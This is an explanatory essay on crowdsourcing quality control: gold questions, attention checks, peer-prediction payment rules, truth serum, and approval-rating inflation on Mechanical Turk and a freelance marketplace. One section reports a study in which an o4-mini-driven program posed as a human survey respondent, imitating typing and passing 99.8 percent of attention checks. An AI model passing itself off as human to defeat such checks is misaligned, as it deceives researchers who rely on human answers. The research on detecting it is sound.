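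The defences either take a lot of expert work or are weak. To make gold photographs appear no more often than ordinary ones, the requester in the example would need 2,500 of them instead of 100, so an expert would have to label a quarter as many photographs as the batch contains. She could ask fewer gold questions, but then she would learn less about each worker. The abstract of *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, another paper from the same project, describes the most common countermeasures as ineffective in practice. Checco and colleagues conclude that requesters and platforms should rebuild quality control around trust and rely less on watching workers and reacting to what they do. A vendor that keeps its workers for months could reasonably aim for this, but it is hard to see how a requester could do it with workers it doesn't know who stay for ten minutes.

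### Telling workers which questions were gold

Some requesters tell workers about each gold question right after they answer it, a practice known as visible gold. Hettiachchi and colleagues, who all worked at Amazon at the time of the study, tested it on Mechanical Turk with workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. They used 140 photographs, ten for each face count from 1 to 14, and paid about four cents per face.

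Each box's score was the area it shared with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect box scored 100 percent and a missed face scored zero. With ordinary pay and no feedback, the average was 73.7 percent, and workers did worse on photographs with more faces.

The team then tried several standard remedies. Paying for each photograph according to its number of faces lowered the average to 69.1, and a low base payment with a bonus for each correct box lowered it to 59.5. Having workers add to each other's boxes gave the worst result, 55.6. Splitting photographs into smaller jobs didn't help either.

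Visible gold was the only remedy in this first round that improved the score. After submitting a gold photograph, a worker saw her boxes next to the correct ones, with a score for each and a count of the faces she had missed. With one gold photograph for every four ordinary ones, the average rose to 75.5. Putting all the gold at the start gave the same average, but quality then declined as workers went on, whereas it held steady when the gold continued. A schedule with frequent gold at first and less later scored 75.7 and used 11 gold photographs in 100, compared with 20 for the regular schedule. Promising a bonus for good gold scores made no detectable difference compared with warning workers about bad ones.

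A final version reached 79.3, 5.6 points above the original. It showed workers their running scores, paid bonuses at two levels of quality, and immediately followed each failed gold photograph with another. It stopped workers who failed three in a row and had a low overall average. Most of the extra gain came on photographs with many faces.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning. The final version changed several things at once, including which workers could stay. Even in the earlier versions, which blocked nobody, many workers left after a few photographs, and the weaker ones may have been more likely to leave. The participants came from a pool of more than 8,000 workers who had already qualified for this type of task, so the study provides little evidence of how visible gold affects people who intend to cheat.

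Telling workers which questions were gold lets honest workers see when a gold answer is wrong and object. If the gold stays hidden, they only see their score fall, if they see anything. But workers who know which questions were gold can also warn the next person more easily.

### Attention checks and language models

Survey researchers use a simpler test called an attention check. It may tell the respondent which answer to choose ("Please select the first option"), so anyone who isn't reading will probably get it wrong. These checks were a sensible defence against bored people and simple bots, but language models are good at following written instructions.

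For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completed online surveys on its own using OpenAI's o4-mini model. A prompt of about 500 words, with no guidance on individual questions, instructed the model to answer as a person with a given age, education, income and home state, and to remember its earlier answers. Other parts of the program imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The program passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On another question, where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

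Westwood ran the program himself, so the pass rate measures what such a program can do, not how many respondents use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and other researchers overstate the danger and mix up separate risks. One member of their group works at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply.

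Ordinary gold questions are harder to pass than attention checks because the worker has to label the item correctly. But they don't show who produced the answer. A worker who gives every photograph to a model that recognises bicycles will do well on the gold questions. The requester may not mind if the labels are right, but she should if she is paying for people's opinions, because the model's answers are not evidence of what people think.

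### Gold questions for preferences

Many comparisons between two chatbot replies have no certain answer. Suppose careful readers split 60 to 40 over each pair of replies. On ten such pairs, a careful worker would match the majority six times on average and a worker clicking at random would match it five times, so a test made up of such pairs would hardly distinguish the two workers.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing gold questions with nearly certain answers that also look like the rest of the work. To find them, they use a reward model, which is a model that developers train to predict which reply people will prefer. It gives each reply a score, r₁ or r₂, and these formulas turn the two scores into a measure of certainty:

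p = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

c = 2 × |p − ½|

Here p is the predicted chance that people prefer the first reply, and c runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete certainty. If the first reply scores two points higher, p is 0.88 and c is 0.76. The buyer ranks all the pairs by c and takes the top ones as gold.

Liu and colleagues tested this method on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model's most confident 10 percent of predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90 percent of the time. One dataset contained ratings by GPT-4 instead of people, so it is weaker evidence about human preferences. Even a 5 percent error rate in gold questions would be a problem, because it would penalise workers for good answers. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the selected pairs before using them.

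They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two replies in nine comparisons, two of which were gold. Half of the participants got gold pairs chosen by the reward model. The other half got the same pairs as attention checks, with an added instruction to select a particular reply. Everyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven, both checks right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong | Gap |
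|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Same pairs with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold pairs separated good and bad work somewhat better, which fits the idea that workers notice an odd instruction and become careful for just that question. But the gaps differ by only about four points, with 45 people in each half and seven comparisons per person, so the difference could easily be chance. There were also only two gold questions, and someone guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, for real projects.

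The seven other comparisons also had fairly clear answers, because Liu and colleagues needed a way to score them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether workers who pass the gold questions also take care over close calls, where a developer most needs human judgment. If gold questions are chosen by a reward model's certainty, a worker who lets a chatbot choose would also be likely to pass, because pairs that are easy for one model are probably easy for others.

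## Can work be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

When too few answers are known to create gold questions, requesters can check work with peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. The requester pays each worker according to how her answers relate to other workers' answers, and designs the payments so that reading each item and answering honestly should earn the most.

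### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme is to pay a bonus whenever two workers give the same answer. Suppose workers check chatbot replies for dangerous content, and 90 percent of the replies are safe. Two careful workers who are each right 90 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 82 percent of replies. Two workers who click "safe" every time agree on all of them, so they earn more bonuses than the careful workers without reading the replies.

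A lazy worker who clicks "safe" on every reply matches a careful partner 82 percent of the time, because the partner calls 82 percent of the replies safe. Two careful workers match each other at exactly the same rate.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction for yes-or-no questions:

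score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

The second term estimates how often the two workers would agree by chance, which Cohen's kappa also subtracts. To compute it, the requester compares one worker's answer about one reply with her partner's answer about a different reply. Workers who always say "safe" always match, whether on the same reply or different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Workers who answer by coin toss also score 0 on average.

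The two careful workers each say "safe" 82 percent of the time, so on different replies they match with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.705. Their score is 0.82 − 0.705 = 0.115. The requester multiplies the score by a sum large enough to make the effort worthwhile.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that under this rule it is an equilibrium for every worker to make an effort and answer honestly, meaning no worker can gain by doing otherwise while the rest continue. They also proved that no other equilibrium pays workers more. They assumed that a worker who makes no effort is right only half the time, and that workers can't collude because they don't know who their partners are.

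Even when those assumptions hold, the scores are noisy. When the subtraction uses one other item per worker, a careful worker's average over 100 replies would usually fall between about 0.01 and 0.22. A worker who clicked "safe" every time would usually average between −0.11 and 0.11 if her partners were careful, so the ranges overlap.

A chatbot breaks both assumptions. It gives a worker good answers for no effort, and it lets strangers coordinate without exchanging a word.

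| What both workers do | Match on the same reply | Match on different replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always click "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Read carefully, each right 90% of the time | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |
| Read perfectly | 100% | 82% | 0.18 |
| Paste the answers of one chatbot that is right 90% of the time | 100% | 70.5% | 0.295 |
| Click "safe" if the file number is even | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

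The copiers score more than twice as high as the careful pair, and higher than two workers who never make a mistake. The chatbot's errors raise their score because it calls more replies dangerous than really are, which makes its answers more varied, and agreement on varied answers scores higher. A worker who pastes the chatbot's answers while her partner reads carefully scores 0.115, the same as if she had read the replies herself. In this example, pasting never scores lower than honest work, whatever the partner does.

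The file-number trick follows from a result in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). The paper studies students who grade each other's essays and can see an essay's length or grammatical mistakes at a glance. It proves that a payment rule can't guarantee that honesty earns the most if the rule uses only the workers' reports and the requester doesn't know in advance what pattern honest answers would form. Payments then depend only on the pattern of answers, so if careful judgments and an easily seen feature produce the same pattern, workers who report the feature earn the same money with less effort.

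### Bayesian truth serum

The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule was designed for questions with a true answer, even if nobody knows it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, wanted honest answers about opinions, including from people who expect to be in the minority. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Her answer then scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

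score for an answer = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 40 percent of workers call a comment hostile, but the workers had predicted, on average, that 30 percent would. The answer "hostile" scores log(40/30), or 0.29. "Not hostile" scores log(60/70), or −0.15, even though most workers chose it. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004), people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it. The method relies on this tendency. A worker who finds the comment hostile will therefore expect people who don't to underestimate how common her reaction is. If they do, "hostile" should turn out to be more common than predicted, so her best choice is to say what she thinks.

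This method requires every worker to make a forecast as well as a judgment. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the guarantee also requires the number of respondents per item to grow without limit, whereas a requester typically buys only a few labels per item. A later version works with small groups, but its workers earn the maximum by all giving the same answer.

The evidence is better for surveys with many respondents. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found that the method made answers more honest on questions where they knew what the distribution of honest answers should be. It also changed the answers in a marketing survey, but they didn't know the honest distribution there, so nobody could tell whether the new answers were more honest.

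### Checking a small sample

Gao and colleagues also considered a requester who has an expert check a random share p of each worker's answers, pays a bonus based on those, and pays a flat amount for everything else. Honest work then pays best if

p × (bonus from careful work − bonus from the best lazy strategy) > cost of the effort

Suppose the requester pays a dollar a point for the same-minus-different score between the worker's answers and the expert's, and the expert is always right. In the example with 90 percent safe replies, a worker who is right 90 percent of the time earns an average of 14.4 cents per checked reply, and one who always clicks "safe" averages nothing. If a worker needs one cent to make reading a reply worthwhile, checking 7 percent of the answers is enough, because the careful worker's bonus then averages just over one cent across all replies.

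Gao and colleagues proved that replacing the flat pay with peer prediction, so that unchecked answers also provide an incentive, requires at least as many expert checks under every suitable rule they knew of. When everybody else is pasting from a chatbot, a worker who starts reading carefully loses 0.18 points on each unchecked reply, and the expert checks have to make up for that loss too. She would not have this loss under flat pay. The proof considers only the number of checks, not the total amount paid, which is reasonable for student grades but less so for wages.

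Expert checks still become expensive as the workforce grows, since checking seven percent of a million answers means checking 70,000. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) therefore arranges workers in a hierarchy. A supervisor repeats one item done by each worker on the top level, each of those workers repeats one item done by each worker directly below her, and so on. A worker who disagrees with her reviewer receives a penalty. With ten workers under each reviewer, the supervisor checks ten answers whether the hierarchy contains 100 workers or 100,000. Reviewers do their checks as part of ordinary labeling, and nobody knows which items a worker and her reviewer will both label.

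The scheme keeps every worker's error rate below a chosen limit ε if the penalty C is large enough:

C ≥ k × m / (1 − 2ε)

Here k is the number of items per worker, and m is the rate at which the effort per item rises as the error rate falls, measured at ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε allows for reviewers' mistakes, which sometimes penalise a right answer or excuse a wrong one. Suppose each worker does ten items, the limit ε is 10 percent, and cutting the error rate by one percentage point takes a tenth of a cent's worth of effort per item. Then m is 10 cents, and the penalty has to be at least $1.25. At three cents an item the whole job pays only 30 cents, so a requester who can only withhold payment can't impose a penalty that large and would have to offer a bonus of that size instead.

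Workers also need to know their level. Those on the top level work carefully because the supervisor checks them, those on the next level because careful workers check them, and so on down to the bottom. A worker who doesn't know her level knows only that another worker will probably check her. If she expects the others to give the same answer every time, her best choice is to give that answer too.

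Chatbots create a different problem for expert checks. The bonus has to reward the accuracy that a worker's effort adds, and a good chatbot leaves her little to add. If a careful worker is right 95 percent of the time and the chatbot 90 percent, reading earns her only 1.8 cents more per checked reply than pasting the chatbot's answer. The requester then has to check 56 percent of the answers instead of 7 percent.

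In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general form of this result for workers who correct an AI assistant's suggestions. If the assistant is wrong with probability p and the requester pays a fixed bonus per correct answer, the expected payment needed to sustain effort grows in proportion to 1/p. Suppose checking a suggestion takes effort worth one cent to the worker and catches every error. The bonus must then be at least 10 cents when the assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, and $1 when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. More elaborate payments based on accuracy also have to grow without limit as p approaches zero, though possibly more slowly.

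Their remedy is to plant wrong suggestions in a small share of items and pay a bonus for correcting them. If 5 percent of items contain a planted error and the bonus is 20 cents, checking an item earns one cent on average, however good the assistant is. The planted errors are gold questions for catching workers who accept suggestions without checking, and they work only if workers can't recognise them. The method also assumes that the requester controls the assistant. A worker could use her own chatbot to correct the planted errors and collect the bonuses. The requester would then need items that her chatbot gets wrong, and Yin and colleagues warn that adding such items may distort the dataset.

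### Correcting for a known model's answers

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to try to remove the advantage of copying a chatbot's answers. The requester also has a chatbot label the items, groups them by its label, and computes the same-minus-different score within each group.

In the earlier example, suppose the requester's chatbot gives exactly the answers that the copiers paste. Among the replies the chatbot calls safe, the copiers always say "safe", so they agree as often on different replies as on the same one and score 0. They also score 0 among the replies it calls dangerous, for the same reason. But half of the replies it calls dangerous are really safe, and careful workers tend to agree on which ones. The careful pair therefore scores about 0.07 overall, which is less than the original 0.115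 but more than the copiers score.

Real chatbots don't repeat themselves so exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined two assumptions:

- **Strong assumption:** once the requester knows her own chatbot's answer, a copier's pasted answer tells her almost nothing more about the truth or about other copiers' answers. This would protect against any form of cheating, including reading an item and then blending one's own judgment with the chatbot's.
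- **Weak assumption:** after the same correction, honest workers' answers are still more closely related to each other than pasted answers are to each other or to honest ones. This protects only against simpler cheating, in which a worker does some items honestly and copies or guesses the rest.

Tests of the strong and weak assumptions used 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labeled the same items several times. The strong assumption generally failed, because two runs of one model still shared something that a third run didn't account for. The weak assumption generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers.

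To test detection, Zhang and colleagues treated the original workers as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheats. Up to 20 percent of the workers pasted GPT-4's answers, up to 20 percent guessed, and up to 20 percent usually gave the most common answer. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat, averaged over many mixtures, where 50 percent is no better than chance.

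| Data | Plain agreement | Same minus different | Dawid and Skene's method | Corrected for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 66% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| Offensiveness | 80% | 92% | 89% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 60% | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| Preferences | 65% | 70% | 68% | 85% |

The correction added only one or two points to the uncorrected score on the comments, but 15 on the preferences. It helped most with difficult mixtures of cheats. In the worst tenth of mixtures for preferences, the uncorrected score was 43 percent or less, so it ranked the cheats above the honest workers more often than not. The corresponding figure for the corrected score was 77 percent. When few workers used a chatbot, or each used a different one, older methods such as Dawid and Skene's worked well because the copiers stood out from the other workers.

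The requester doesn't need a chatbot label for every item. Chatbot labels for half of them were enough to beat the uncorrected score in all but one combination of dataset and model. If she doesn't know which chatbot workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score with each likely chatbot and keeping the lowest score.

These results come from simple simulated cheats and models that are now old. Some of the original workers may also have cheated, which would make the method look worse than it is. Even so, at 85 percent, a cheat outscores an honest worker in about 15 comparisons out of 100. That may be good enough for choosing whose work to review, but refusing to pay someone on that basis alone would be unfair. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if models become much better than people at a task, workers may score higher for sharing human mistakes.

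### Use outside experiments

The clearest practical use is in teaching. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system that used random checks by teaching staff instead of peer prediction worked well over three years in a large class. Experiments with peer prediction had produced mixed results by 2016. Participants answered truthfully in some studies but coordinated on uninformative answers in another. Bayesian truth serum has remained mostly a research tool. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects on art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

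For commercial labeling, the evidence is mainly proofs and simulations. Zhang and colleagues describe no deployment, and *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests its payment scheme only in simulation. A requester would probably also struggle to explain such a score to a worker who disputes her pay, since it depends on other people's answers and on items she never saw.

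Some researchers now apply peer prediction to AI systems instead of paid workers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models by having one model predict a second model's answer from a third's. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) replaces the other workers with repeated, independent attempts by the same worker. Independent attempts are easy to get from software but not from a person, who remembers her first answer.

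## Why did approval ratings stop separating good workers from bad?

Gold questions, repeated labels and expert checks all add to the cost of a job. Filtering workers by approval rate costs a requester almost nothing, because it relies on earlier requesters' checks. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could exclude workers whose approval rate was below, say, 95 percent. The filter works only if requesters reject bad work, and most rarely did.

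### The case for a 95 percent cutoff

In *Reputation as a sufficient condition for data quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014), Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti made the case for filtering workers by approval rating. They gave personality questionnaires to 458 American workers with approval rates above 95 percent and 236 with lower rates. Among those who also received attention checks, 2.6 percent of the high-rated workers failed at least one, compared with 33.9 percent of the low-rated workers. One check asked whether workers had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television, and 16.4 percent of the low-rated workers indicated that they had.

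The high-rated workers also answered related questions more consistently. Their answers reproduced a well-known effect in which people's estimates shift towards an arbitrary number they have just considered. Low-rated workers showed this effect only if they had passed every attention check. Giving these checks to high-rated workers did not improve their data, so Peer and colleagues concluded that a high approval rate was enough on its own.

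In a second experiment, about 80 percent of highly rated workers who had completed more than 500 jobs passed a new set of checks, compared with 71 percent of those who had completed fewer than 100. Based on these results, the Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data*, an article for researchers, recommended requiring at least 95 percent approval and 500 approved jobs, and relayed a warning that this rule might not hold forever. Publications in the Scopus database have cited the 2014 paper 1,451 times.

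Low-rated workers were already hard to find in Peer and colleagues' second experiment. In ten days, the researchers got only 30 responses from workers with approval rates below 90 percent, even though they reposted the job daily and raised the pay from 70 cents to a dollar. They had recruited 537 high-rated workers in less than two days. Rejections may have driven bad workers off the platform, or requesters may have been approving too much work, so that bad workers had high ratings too. Peer and colleagues thought the first explanation more likely, because ratings had still predicted quality in their first experiment.

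### Why requesters approve almost everything

Later figures support the second explanation. CloudResearch, a company that helps academics run studies on Mechanical Turk, counted how often the thousands of researchers using its service rejected work. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*. Of these researchers, 49 percent had never rejected a submission and another 38 percent had rejected less than 1 percent of submissions. Across 40 million submissions, the rejection rate was 0.5 percent.

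Studies of survey quality most often find that 8 to 12 percent of responses are poor. If 10 percent of those 40 million submissions were poor, researchers rejected at most one poor submission in twenty. At that rate, a worker who submitted only poor work would have an average approval rate of 95 percent, just enough to pass the standard filter.

Checking labels is often not worth the money. A reviewer paid $15 an hour who spends eight seconds on a three-cent label costs more than the label, and rejecting it saves the requester only three cents. If the requester plans to check quality by comparing workers' answers anyway, it is cheapest to approve the whole batch unread and discard the bad labels later. The approval rate then counts unchecked work as good. Most of the benefit of a careful rejection would also go to other requesters, who would learn about the worker without paying for the check.

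Rejection can have other drawbacks. The worker loses pay and may complain, and workers warn each other about requesters on outside review sites such as Turkopticon. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov found that requesters with good reputations attracted work twice as fast as those with bad ones, at the same quality. A requester known for rejecting work may therefore wait longer for her next batch.

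Academics have further reasons to approve work. Hauser and colleagues note that many university ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold promised payments. Researchers also have no agreed standard for an unacceptable response, and one who rejects a strange answer may be refusing to pay someone who did her best.

A worker can also offset the rejections she does receive by completing many quick jobs, because Mechanical Turk's approval rate counts every submission equally. With 1,000 approvals from jobs that take a few seconds each, she can have 52 longer jobs rejected and still keep her rate above 95 percent.

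### Rising scores on a freelance marketplace

The most detailed evidence on how ratings lose their meaning comes from a different kind of platform, a large freelance marketplace for jobs such as programming, graphic design and data entry. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied its ratings from 2007 to 2016. When a contract ended, the employer rated the freelancer from one to five stars on six qualities, including skills, quality of work and communication, and the platform combined these into one score. Neither side could see the rating it had received before giving its own, so a freelancer couldn't retaliate for a bad rating by giving one.

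The share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33 percent to 85 percent, and the average score rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars. Scores below three stars, once common, almost disappeared. Average scores also rose on four other marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues obtained data, including one for holiday homes.

Ratings might have risen because the work got better. Freelancers gain experience, bad ones leave, and platforms get better at matching people to jobs. To separate such improvements from inflation, Filippas and colleagues used two other measures of satisfaction that employers had less reason to exaggerate.

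For a time the platform also collected private feedback, asking employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again and promising that no freelancer or other employer would see the answer. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Of the employers who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28.4 percent still gave four stars or more in public, but hardly any employers gave a low public rating to a freelancer they would rehire.

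In June 2014, the platform replaced this question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score rose slightly. The same employers gave both scores for the same contracts, so the public scores probably didn't rise because employers were happier.

The other measure was the wording of written reviews, which covered the whole period. Filippas and colleagues trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. If scores had risen only because employers were happier, the scores predicted from their wording should have risen just as much. Between 2006 and 2016 the average score rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average predicted from the text rose only to 4.25. They estimate that inflation accounts for the other 0.61 stars, about 68 percent of the increase.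 When they trained the program on reviews from a later period, the estimate was 57 percent.

Over time, employers also gave more stars when they described work in the same words. Those who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The exact percentage is right only if people used words the same way for nine years. They probably didn't, but if they also came to give written praise more readily, as Filippas and colleagues suspect, the method underestimates inflation. Scores rose by similar amounts among first-time employers, first-time freelancers, cheap jobs and expensive jobs, so a change in who used the platform is unlikely to explain the increase. In the version published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues attribute "much of" the increase to inflation.

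Because scores cannot go above five, inflation left good and excellent freelancers together at the top. It would have done little harm if every score had risen by the same amount, since the ranking of freelancers would have stayed the same. Filippas and colleagues estimated that the share of variation in scores unrelated to which freelancer did the job rose from 32 percent to 70 percent. This estimate assumes that the spread of freelancers' abilities did not change, which nobody could observe directly.

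### Publishing the private scores

In March 2015 the platform began showing each freelancer's average private score on her profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so she couldn't tell who had given which score. Employers could still be honest without much fear of an angry message, but a low score would now hurt the freelancer's chances of finding work.

Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of written reviews changed little. On average, the gap between the actual score and the score predicted from the review text widened by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. When Filippas and colleagues allowed for a trend, the gap jumped by about 0.07 points and then grew by about 0.01 points a month. These changes were small but in the same direction as the inflation in public scores.

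Filippas and colleagues conclude that the scores rose because many employers didn't want to damage somebody's livelihood. They acknowledge another possibility, that freelancers started telling employers how much the private score mattered. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation, since the scores remained nearly anonymous.

### How honest employers start to inflate

Filippas and colleagues built a model of this choice. An employer who has received bad work gives a good score anyway if

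b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is the value the employer places on telling the truth, Δw is the pay the freelancer loses because of a bad score, and c is the fraction of that loss the employer feels herself, through guilt or complaints.

Suppose half of all freelancers are strong and succeed at 80 percent of their jobs, while the other half are weak and succeed at 20 percent. A success is worth $100 to the employer, and a failure is worth nothing. Employers see only a freelancer's latest score and pay what they expect her work to be worth.

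| Employers who report bad work honestly | Pay after a good score | Pay after a bad score | Loss from a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $68 | $32 | $36 |
| 50% | $56 | $32 | $24 |
| 0% | $50 | $32 | $18 |

Suppose also that each employer values honesty at $6, and that the share of the freelancer's loss each employer feels is spread evenly between zero and half. If everyone starts out honest, a bad score costs the freelancer $36. Two thirds of employers feel more than a sixth of that loss, so they would rather lie, and they begin to inflate scores as they encounter bad work. Once half of employers are inflating, a bad score costs the freelancer only $24. Now only the half of employers who feel more than a quarter of the loss prefer to lie, so inflation stops spreading. Good scores have risen from 50 percent of jobs to 75 percent, although the work is no better.

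This matches the data, where scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. It does not match Filippas and colleagues' verbal explanation, that inflation feeds itself. They argue that each rise in the average makes an honest low score more unusual and therefore more harmful, so more employers avoid giving one. In the table, the loss from a low score shrinks as lying spreads, because a good score comes to mean less while a bad score means the same as before.

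To make bad scores more harmful in their model, Filippas and colleagues add a third outcome, terrible work, which only weak freelancers produce and every employer reports honestly. Suppose there are equal numbers of weak and strong freelancers. Weak ones do terrible work on 10 percent of jobs and mediocre work on 70 percent, while strong ones do mediocre work on 20 percent. If employers give bad scores for both terrible and mediocre work, 20 percent of the freelancers with a bad score are strong. If employers excuse all mediocre work, only weak freelancers get bad scores.

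Even then, a good score also loses value. In this example, when everyone is honest, a freelancer with a good score is 60 percentage points more likely to be strong than one with a bad score. When employers excuse all mediocre work, the difference falls to 53 points. The self-feeding spiral is therefore plausible, but it depends on further assumptions. The evidence is better for the simpler claim that employers soften their scores when those scores have consequences.

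It is also unclear how far the result applies to Mechanical Turk. An employer on the freelance marketplace usually chooses one person, may talk to her beforehand and sees what she produced. The model predicts that ratings inflate most in such personal dealings. A requester with 10,000 labels from strangers is less likely to feel guilty about rejecting one, and is also less likely to have looked at it.

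### What the rating was worth on Mechanical Turk

In *A panel for lemons?*, Matherly (2019) tested Mechanical Turk's ratings in five studies with 1,875 workers. Requesters rated workers so positively that the ratings did not distinguish most of them, except at the top of the scale and through special status markers. He advised researchers to require 99 percent approval instead of 95. The workers had all chosen to take part in research, and most of the tasks were subjective, which may have hidden some differences in quality.

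In a preregistered study, Hauser and colleagues compared three groups of Mechanical Turk workers. CloudResearch had already examined workers on the platform and put about 100,000 on an approved list and about 65,000 on a blocked list. The team recruited 300 people from each list and another 300 through the usual filter of 95 percent approval and 100 completed jobs. This last group could include people from either list, as well as workers CloudResearch had never examined.

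| Measure | Approved | Standard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Offered more than $20 for a soft drink | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |

Participants answered a question from a classic experiment in which people will usually pay more for a drink from a fancy resort than for the same drink from a run-down shop. One person offered $780,000. The approved group showed this difference most strongly, the standard group showed it less, and the blocked group did not show it at all.

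Five of the six researchers worked at CloudResearch, which sells access to Mechanical Turk workers, so the firm had an interest in this result. The researchers did publish their data and materials. A subtler problem is that the company had built its lists partly from surveys with similar quality checks. People who had passed such checks before were likely to pass them again, so the study is weaker evidence of whether they would label photographs well.

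The comparison also lacked a group recruited without any approval requirement, so it can't show how much the 95 percent cutoff helped. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) included such a group in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, which used data from May to September 2024. They recruited one group with no requirement, one with at least 95 percent approval, and one from the Masters, Amazon's own selection of workers. Everyone answered a short questionnaire and then a slightly reworded version of it, with easy checks such as "Calculate 17 − 12" mixed in.

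Workers with an approval rating of at least 95 percent missed many checks and often contradicted themselves, much like workers recruited without any requirement. In a pilot, the strictest set of checks would have excluded 80 to 85 percent of both groups but almost none of the Masters. Shimoni and Axelrod cite an earlier finding that almost everyone recruited without restrictions already had a rating of at least 95 percent, which explains why the cutoff made so little difference.

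These results don't show when the rating failed or that lenient requesters were solely to blame. A wave of fraudulent survey responses in 2018 also changed who was on the platform. Lenient approval helps explain why the rating did not keep out the workers who submitted them.

Researchers have been slow to adjust. Shimoni and Axelrod found 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk. Almost a quarter relied on a 95 percent approval cutoff, two thirds set no requirement, and one used the Masters qualification.

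Raising the cutoff to 99 percent, as Matherly advised, leaves few people to hire. Hauser and colleagues also recruited workers with at least 99 percent approval and 1,000 completed jobs, but found fewer than 3,500 on the whole platform. Nearly all of them were already on one of CloudResearch's two lists, so the team did not analyse them as a separate group. A higher cutoff also doesn't make requesters read the work, and it makes each unfair rejection more harmful to workers, because someone with 1,000 submissions can have 50 rejections at a 95 percent cutoff but only 10 at 99 percent.

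### Alternatives to the approval rate

Employers on the freelance marketplace were franker in private ratings, but the scores began to inflate when the platform published them. A platform could keep private ratings secret and use them only to decide whom to recommend. Employers might still become more generous if they learned that workers lose jobs because of low private scores.

In *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, Garg and Johari (2018) tried changing the scale instead. In the summer of 2018, the same freelance marketplace added an optional question to its feedback form for 90 days and randomly assigned employers to different versions. One version asked for a score from 0 to 5. Another offered six descriptions: terrible, mediocre, good, great, phenomenal and "Best possible freelancer!" Others asked employers to compare the freelancer with their expectations or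 with people they had hired before.

Employers gave the highest possible rating 80.6 percent of the time on the numeric scale, but at most 35.8 percent of the time on the worded scales. Garg and Johari suggest that employers don't feel dishonest when they give five stars for ordinary work, since everyone knows that five stars means acceptable. Calling an ordinary freelancer the best they have ever hired, however, is an obvious falsehood. In the terms of the earlier model, the wording gives employers a stronger reason not to lie. It also gives them several ways to be pleasant without choosing the top answer.

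One version of the question included a promise that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score, which made no detectable difference to the ratings. If employers inflate ratings out of sympathy, the promise should have lowered them. But the question appeared among the private ones, so employers may already have thought their answers wouldn't hurt the freelancer.

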